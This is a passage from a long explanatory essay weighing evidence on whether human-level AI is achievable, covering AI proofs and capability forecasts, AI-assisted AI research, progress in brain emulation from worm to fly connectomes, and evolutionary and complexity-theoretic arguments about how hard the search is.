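additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. A shortcut like the determinant's would take at most a fixed power of n, and n<sup>k</sup> is the same as exp(k log n). However large k is, (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually exceeds k log n by as much as one likes, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps that the best known method takes, so the exact difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

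A few days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

The final chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python argues that language models only retrieve and reapply functions they memorized in training. It notes that a network trained on photographs will classify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The proofs make this explanation hard to accept unless "reapply" includes combining old pieces into constructions that specialists have never seen, which is also how human mathematicians do much of their work.

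These results are also limited as evidence of a path. Mathematical problems suit reinforcement learning unusually well because they can be stated exactly and a program can check the answers. Most of the tasks people do at work have neither advantage.

### Predictions that came true

Lakatos judged a research program by whether it predicted new facts that researchers then confirmed. Hoffmann and colleagues met this standard on a small scale when they correctly predicted, from experiments on smaller models, that Chinchilla would beat a model four times its size.

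Forecasts of time horizons have a mixed record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They had not, although they were growing faster than in previous years. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a guess made early in 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. About a month later, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the post concluded that the guess was too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of spending on computation, but METR's results in November 2026 still showed exponential growth in some abilities.

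Halley calculated the comet's return from a theory of gravity, whereas these forecasters mostly extrapolated a trend. No theory explains why horizons double at a particular rate, so nobody can derive when the doubling will stop. The trend is weaker support for a forecast than Newton's theory was for Halley's, but it is much stronger than what Cyc's leaders could offer when their predicted dates passed.

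The proofs meet a different standard that skeptics chose themselves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have said that powerful AI was near if AI solved major mathematical problems. He criticizes people who now dismiss each achievement and ask for the next one. His criticism is fair to anyone who changed the standard after AI met it, but the standard itself could have been wrong, as was the earlier standard of beating the world chess champion.

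Research on learned systems is a progressive program by Lakatos's test, and Kassan's and Berger's label no longer fits it. Its researchers have confirmed predictions about error and performance on tests, but they have not yet confirmed that the same methods are enough to reach human-level general intelligence.

### The survey of AI researchers

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of 475 researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Their doubt deserves weight because they knew the field well. But the question covered only scaling, so a researcher who expects a learned system to succeed after two or three new ideas would also have answered "unlikely".

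The approaches have also changed since the researchers answered. At that time, the best models had time horizons of at most about an hour, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems was only beginning to drive progress. The gains since then came from new training methods as well as larger models, so the respondents may still have been right that scaling alone would fall short. But the gains also show that we can conclude little from that answer about learned systems in general.

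A more specific version of the doubt has held up better. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, and AI companies have deliberately targeted them. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check tasks may not have improved as quickly.

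METR's November tests included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. Newsroom America says the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

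### Slow learning and missing abilities

The writer Yarrow Bouchard objects that current systems learn slowly and need huge amounts of data. Bouchard adds that researchers have not yet solved several problems that general intelligence depends on, such as how a system can keep learning from experience after its training ends.

Language models are trained on far more words than a child hears. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard 100 million by the age of ten. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. The child also sees, touches and moves, so a word count leaves out part of what the child learns from, but no language model could learn to talk from 100 million words as well as a ten-year-old does.

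This need not prevent a machine from matching people, because developers can train a model once and then copy it as often as they like. It matters most where data are scarce. The scaling law makes the problem worse, because another large reduction in error would take many times more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. Reinforcement learning has partly removed this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt an unlimited number of problems and learn from each result. It has helped less in subjects where answers take years to test or experts disagree about what is correct.

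Bouchard's point about learning after training has had no comparable answer. A new employee who spends six months on a project becomes much better at it. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, although the model can read notes and documents from earlier work. METR compares models with people who are new to a task, which leaves out this advantage. Even a very long horizon is therefore weak evidence of how a model would compare with someone who has worked on the same project for years.

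### Using AI to do AI research

Langford suggested in 2009 that the best evidence of AI might be a machine that could substantially improve its own abilities. Such a machine would also greatly strengthen the claim that a path exists, because it could help find any missing steps.

AI already speeds up the people who do this research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered a single task and compared two AI models rather than people with and without AI.

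METR has also examined research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check these figures properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence allowed several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier, and now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

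AI systems have been much less successful at research that calls for judgment. Designing tests for AI systems is part of AI research, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. According to Newsroom America, developers cannot easily apply reinforcement learning to work such as choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

METR's result covers only one kind of task, and its staff might have rejected many designs by people too. But a machine would need this kind of judgment to find the missing steps by itself, and in November 2026 the models METR tested did not show it.

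## How far copying a brain has got

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. Developers of learned systems have to find out how to produce intelligence, but an accurate enough copy of a human brain would have the original's abilities even if nobody understood them. A successful emulation would also be the most direct test of the claim that a computer can simulate a brain, which so far rests on well-tested physics rather than a working example.

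*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it copies the processes inside the original, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever trace the memory had left.

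### From a dead brain to a running model

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to do the following:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) thick, and image each one with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.
3. Trace each neuron from section to section with software, and correct the software's mistakes by hand. The finished map of neurons and connections is a connectome.
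4. Assign properties to each neuron and connection, such as whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, how strongly, and after what delay.
5. Simulate the network on a computer, preferably with a simulated body and surroundings.
6. Compare the model with the living animal, including how each responds when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

Imaging destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity beforehand. They need the recordings to work out properties that the images don't show and to check the finished model. Researchers have both recordings and a connectome for very few animals, so most models combine data from different individuals.

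### Which details a copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which someone might try to copy a brain. From level 4 onward, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in a conventional AI program |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
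| 4 | Single neurons, their pulses and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | How proteins join into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10 | The random behavior of single molecules |
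| 11 | Quantum effects |

Most participants in their workshop expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. A more detailed level requires more computation and more measurement. Electron microscope images show which neurons connect, as level 4 requires, but reveal very little about the ion channels and transmitters needed for levels 5 and 6.

Ari Schulman raised the same problem in The New Atlantis, after IBM researchers in 2009 announced a brain simulation that some reporters described as matching a cat. Schulman asked which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation can leave out. The IBM researchers left out everything smaller than a neuron and represented neurons only by their electrical pulses, without giving a reason. Schulman pointed out that if they had simplified the neurons further, they could have run more of them on the same computer and announced an "ape-scale" or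 "human-scale" simulation that meant just as little. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of progress.

Schulman also thought that small inaccuracies might either cancel out as noise or add up until the model behaved nothing like the original. The brain tolerates random disturbances in the timing of its signals, which suggests that random errors would mostly cancel. But a model that leaves out a whole kind of signal makes the same error everywhere, and those errors may not cancel. Researchers can find out which omissions matter only by building models of animals small enough to measure thoroughly.

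### The worm

In his 2006 argument, Kassan cited the lack of a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimeter long. John White and colleagues published a map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, after about fifteen years of work. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which join neurons electrically. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the work, so they traced the neurons with colored pens on printed images. The map combines parts of five worms, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms.

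Forty years later, no model reproduces the full range of the worm's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons. The map shows where the connections are but not what they do, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its neurons. Many of the worm's neurons also send signals that vary smoothly in strength, so a standard model of pulse-firing neurons does not suit them.

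The map also leaves out signals that do not cross synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that carry messages between cells, sometimes over a distance. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the map, because neurons also send messages outside the synapses. No simulation yet includes neuropeptides, an omission that probably matters.

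Other details may matter less. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age, yet both worms crawl, feed and avoid harm in much the same way. Either many of those connections have little effect on behavior or something else compensates for the differences, and a map of the connections cannot show which.

The models have still improved. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its nervous system drives its body, but the body sends no signals back, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags toward an attractive chemical as a real worm does. But its builders adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms, so that resemblance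 is not independent evidence that the model is right. They have not yet added the remaining neurons and behaviors.

Recordings are also scarce. No one has recorded 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once. In one of the larger studies, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the head of a moving worm, sampling them less than twice a second in 16-minute sessions. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Nobody has yet collected the data that an emulation would need, so the poor results so far are weak evidence that a worm is too complex to emulate.

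### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing.

Philip Shiu, who is also one of the authors of the 2025 report, and colleagues turned this map into a very simple model. Each neuron is a single voltage that drifts back toward a resting value. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron sends a pulse and starts again. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

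w = s × n × W,

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the same constant for the whole brain. W was the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

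They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular neurons. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91 percent of 164 predictions. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines much of what these circuits do, because a model with one adjustable number is hard to tune to fit known results. But the tests mainly concerned feeding and the grooming of antennae, so the 91 percent does not measure how much of a fly's overall behavior the model reproduces. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, its connections never change, and it has no gap junctions and no body.

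In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, credited the result with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure that appears to come from Shiu's 164 predictions. Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the company combined a published model of the fly's body, a connectome and part of the visual system, and used reinforcement learning to join them. Brunton, a researcher whose team built a model to illustrate the pitfalls, said such training can capture fly behavior very well even when the model is not biologically realistic. A virtual fly may therefore walk convincingly because of the training rather than the copied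 wiring.

A map of the brain alone also leaves out circuits that help control the body. In June 2026 researchers published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The mapped circuits are largely local and work together to produce behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, this map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and has more neurons than any other brain map to date.

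Within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how the demonstrations worked. The fly in the Beat Saber demonstration had been trained on a single music track and could not play others. Other projects added a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program could produce most of the behaviour. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to go all the way from sensation to movement is an unsolved research problem.

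### Pieces of mouse and human cortex

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mammal's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. Before preserving the tissue, researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons during nearly 19 hours of sessions, so this is one of the rare datasets that include both structure and activity from the same animal. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output.

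A related study trained an artificial network on recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos, and its units developed the same preferences for the angle of a line as the real neurons. But the researchers built it without using the wiring, so by the definitions above it is a simulation, not an emulation. A faithful copy of the cubic millimeter would also be hard to test on its own, because many of its inputs come from elsewhere in the brain and a piece of visual cortex has no behavior to compare with an animal's.

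The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, tried to model brain tissue without a measured map of its connections. Its latest large model represents 36 cubic millimeters of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A program connected neurons whose branches came close together, then removed connections until their density matched measurements. The model reproduced several laboratory results, including responses to whisker movement. However, different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce the same activity, so matching these results does not show that the model works as the cortex does.

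The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the tissue from a patient's temporal cortex during epilepsy surgery, and Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Correcting one neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. The map shows the structure of human cortex in great detail, but nobody has derived a working model of human thought or behavior from it.

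Other researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, with 68 billion neurons. The computer took almost ten minutes to simulate each second of activity. It chose the connections at random from statistical rules, because no human connectome exists. A later simulation had 86 billion neurons, matching a whole human brain. These projects show that computers can simulate that many neurons, but they come no closer than IBM's did to answering Schulman's question.

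### Why storage may not be the main obstacle

The images of the human sample take up 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so at the same resolution a static image of all of it would need

1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes,

or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming a resolution of 10 nanometers. The lower figure would fill about 56 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

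One recent compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, which would bring the total down to about 440,000 drives. Once researchers had traced the neurons, they could also delete the images and keep only a list of connections. Five bytes are enough to give each of 86 billion neurons its own number, so ten bytes can record which two neurons a synapse joins. A list of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would need only 1 to 10 petabytes, at most about as much as the images of seven cubic millimeters.

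Producing the images would be harder than storing them. To image a mouse brain in five years, researchers would need 40 to 50 of the fast electron microscopes that one current project uses. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so imaging it in the same time would take at least 120,000 microscopes. Faster methods, such as expansion microscopy, may help. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they can also label particular molecules.

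Tracing has been even more expensive. At three and a half hours per neuron, correcting the tracing of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> hours, or 150 million years of full-time work. For the mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting the tracing. But the cost of tracing has also fallen fastest. Human work on each fly neuron dropped from about 11 hours in an early project to 19 minutes in FlyWire, and newer software makes perhaps a tenth as many of the most important errors. Zanichelli and colleagues think correcting a cubic millimeter of mammal brain may now cost about as much as imaging it.

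Better software cannot make up for missing measurements. Electron microscope images show little about how strong a synapse is or how a neuron behaves electrically, and recordings from the living brains of large animals cover very few of their neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about 150 | 50 percent |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80,000 | 80 percent |
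| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million | 1 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100 with one probe | 0.0000001 percent |

Researchers can record the zebrafish larva's brain so well because the larva is transparent. Mouse brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimeters. In people, doctors can insert probes only during surgery or a clinical trial. Maps of large brains will probably arrive well before recordings of them, because researchers can keep tissue from a dead brain under a microscope for years, which they can't do with a living brain. To emulate a human brain, they would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and they do not yet know how to do this reliably.

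### What success in a small animal would show

A faithful emulation of a fly would answer Schulman's question for flies, because researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stopped behaving like a fly. It would also be strong evidence that a computer can reproduce what nervous tissue does, since fly and human neurons rely on the same basic machinery of ion channels and synapses. Most usefully, it could provide rules for inferring a neuron's function from its structure, which researchers could test in mice. A summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

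Even if the same rules worked for a fly, they might not work for people. The human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Mineault notes that wiring accounts for much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes much of what mammalian cortex does. Fly brains are also much alike. Berg and colleagues found 7,205 types of neuron that were the same in male and female brains, and only 445 that differed or existed in one sex. Typical values for each type of neuron might therefore be enough for a fly, but a copy of a particular person would need the synapse strengths that person had developed through experience. It would also need the rules by which those strengths change, because a copy that could not learn would not have human-level general intelligence.

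The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of when, not if, though it is probably a few decades away. Progress in mapping justifies some optimism, since researchers have gone from 302 neurons to 166,000. Confidence about emulating a human brain is harder to justify, because nobody has completed all the steps for even a worm.

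Brain emulation could fail without showing that a computer cannot do what a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so it could stall for lack of money or staff. It could also stall because some property of living neurons proves impossible to measure. It would be more serious if a worm model still failed after researchers had measured everything they thought relevant. They would then have to look for a detail they had missed, and repeated failure to find one would begin to count against the claim that a computer can simulate nervous tissue.

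If the brain depends on a detail that nobody can find or measure, copying it would fail, but a machine that works differently may match the brain without that detail. Nobody needed a connectome to build the AI systems that proved Valiant's conjecture.

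## What the evolution of the brain shows about the difficulty of the search

Developers who do not copy a brain have to search for a working design. A suitable program could exist but be so rare among possible programs that nobody would ever find it. Evolution is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, so several writers have studied it for clues to how hard the search is.

Chalmers argued in his 2010 paper that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec had reasoned in much the same way since 1976, pointing out that birds, bats and insects flew before people did.

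Engineers have advantages over natural selection. Selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and a better brain may require so much food and slow an animal's growth so much that the animal leaves fewer offspring. Much of selection acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Engineers can select for intelligence alone, and they can avoid repeating changes that always fail.

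*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, the problem cannot be extremely difficult, because a blind process solved it. In the second, engineers could repeat evolution inside a sufficiently fast computer. Both assume that human-level intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, which people cannot infer simply from having evolved.

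### The selection effect

Suppose that a million planets have life, and compare two hypotheses about how often human-level intelligence evolves on them.

| | If intelligence evolves easily | If it is hard to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each planet with life | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of civilizations | 100,000 | 1 |
| Civilizations that find evolution succeeded on their own planet | 100 percent | 100 percent |
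| Chance that a probe sent to a random planet finds a civilization | 10 percent | 0.0001 percent |

Everyone who asks whether intelligence evolves easily will find that it evolved on their own planet, because a planet where it did not evolve has no one to ask. This would be true even in the extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider, where human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Finding a civilization on a planet chosen at random would be different. It would be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the discovery would be 100,000 times as likely if that were true as if it were not.

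### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from the fact that they exist. Under one rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from a class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. On both hypotheses in the table, every member of that class finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. Someone who gave the two hypotheses even odds at the start should therefore keep them even.

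Under a second rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favor hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers like themselves that would exist under each. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 100,000 times as many civilizations, so the odds become 100,000 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis. The owners of the probe would reach the same conclusion.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the rules using a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each in a separate numbered room. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people who haven't yet seen their room numbers should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, although they know the coin is fair. If they then see a number from one to ten, they should think heads and tails are equally likely. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should start at even odds, but after seeing a number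 from one to ten they should put the chance of heads at 100/101. Each rule gives an answer that many people find odd.

The evolutionary argument looks very strong under the Self-Indication Assumption. In the extreme case, someone who accepts this assumption would remain confident that intelligence evolves fairly easily even if all other evidence favored the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption does not favor the easiest possible evolution, because humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no aliens, which would be surprising if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. But a conclusion that almost no fossil or experiment could overturn is a weak basis for judging an engineering project. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the answer depends on the biological evidence.

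### What crows and octopuses add

Observers must come from a lineage that evolved intelligence, but their existence doesn't require other animals on their planet to have evolved it too. If intelligence also appeared in lineages that did not lead to people, this selection effect does not explain those cases.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

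Evolution therefore did not need extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals that learn and use tools, unless some of the luck came earlier. Shulman listed the three remaining possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, the step from crows, octopuses or chimpanzees to people may be very hard, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

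Eyes illustrate the last possibility. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. Early neurons could have had an equally useful feature that arose by a rare accident and was inherited by every intelligent animal on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that crows and octopuses may think in ways that would not extend to human-level intelligence, just as the methods used in chess programs did not extend to other tasks.

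Humans are the only species with human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence about whether the last step to it was hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct.

### The timing of evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets like Earth probably become uninhabitable before it appears. On Earth, it appeared after more than four billion years, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter saw no reason for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, most civilizations would appear early in their star's lifetime, and ours did not.

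The same reasoning limits how many separate pieces of luck evolution needed. Suppose that it had to complete n steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared after 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets that succeed at least this early is

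(4.4 / 5.5)<sup>n</sup> = 0.8<sup>n</sup>.

This probability is 51 percent for three steps, 21 percent for seven (the case the economist Robin Hanson calculated), about 1 percent for 20, and about one in five billion for 100. Evolution therefore probably did not depend on dozens of extremely improbable steps. The model also implies that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

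The calculation does not limit how improbable each step was. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest takes 100 hours. On the rare occasions when all five open in time, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour or a little longer. These times would be similar even if one of the three normally took a million years, so we cannot tell from them how unlikely it was that all five locks would open.

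The difficulty of the search also depends on which evolutionary steps were improbable. If the improbable step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they already have electricity and computers. If it was a step in the evolution of nervous systems, they might have to find it themselves, although they can study living brains. The evidence from animals and timing moderately supports the evolutionary argument, but it does not rule out one extremely improbable step.

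### The cost of repeating evolution

The second version of the argument requires a computer that can do as much selecting as evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation this would take by counting neurons. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, together they have 10<sup>24</sup>. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. A billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, is about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. The table multiplies these figures by the computation needed to simulate a neuron at different levels of detail.

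| Model | Operations a second for each neuron | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| A very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| A neuron with realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Each part of a neuron separately | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

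Shulman and Bostrom published a lower minimum, equivalent to about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations, but the figures they list imply one a thousand times higher.

In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, and multiplied that by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Her estimate is close to the lowest figure in the table.

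Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train its model Grok 4 in 2025, the largest training run then known. Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> operations is 200 trillion times as large. Developers have more computing power now, but even a run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would be too small by a factor of 200 billion. A million B200 chips running at full speed would need about 700 billion years to perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

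The selection effect could mean that even more computation is needed. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, Earth was lucky, and engineers who copied the process would need a million trials on average, or 10<sup>47</sup> operations. But they could also avoid evolution's waste, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They saw no good way to tell which.

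Nobody will simulate evolution neuron by neuron, but developers of neural networks do not need to. Whether an animal survives gives very little information about which of its genes to change, whereas each step of training adjusts every weight separately. Cotra's figure is best read as a high estimate of the computation needed, because it is based on an inefficient method, though this assumes that the evolution of the human brain did not depend on exceptional luck.

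### A theorem about learning from human behavior

Some critics argue that better methods cannot help, because the search is hard for mathematical reasons. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

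They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. The data consist of pairs, each giving a situation and something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that chooses human-like behavior slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n).

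Here s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviors that people might show in that situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, so a random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n, the program needs to succeed only 5.1 percent of the time. The learning method does not have to find such a program on every attempt.

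The theorem states that this problem is intractable. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An intractable problem may be easy to solve when it is small, but the time needed soon becomes impractical as the problem grows. For example, if a method takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps for a situation described by n binary digits, then only 300 digits require about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

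The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each consist of a string of binary digits and one further digit, together with a promise. Either some short, fast program always predicts the further digit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which is the case. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. The rest of the proof runs as follows:

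1. Suppose that a tractable method, M, solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give M its samples as if the strings were situations and the further digits were human behavior.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a good program exists. If it does not, there is very probably none.
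5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore M cannot exist.

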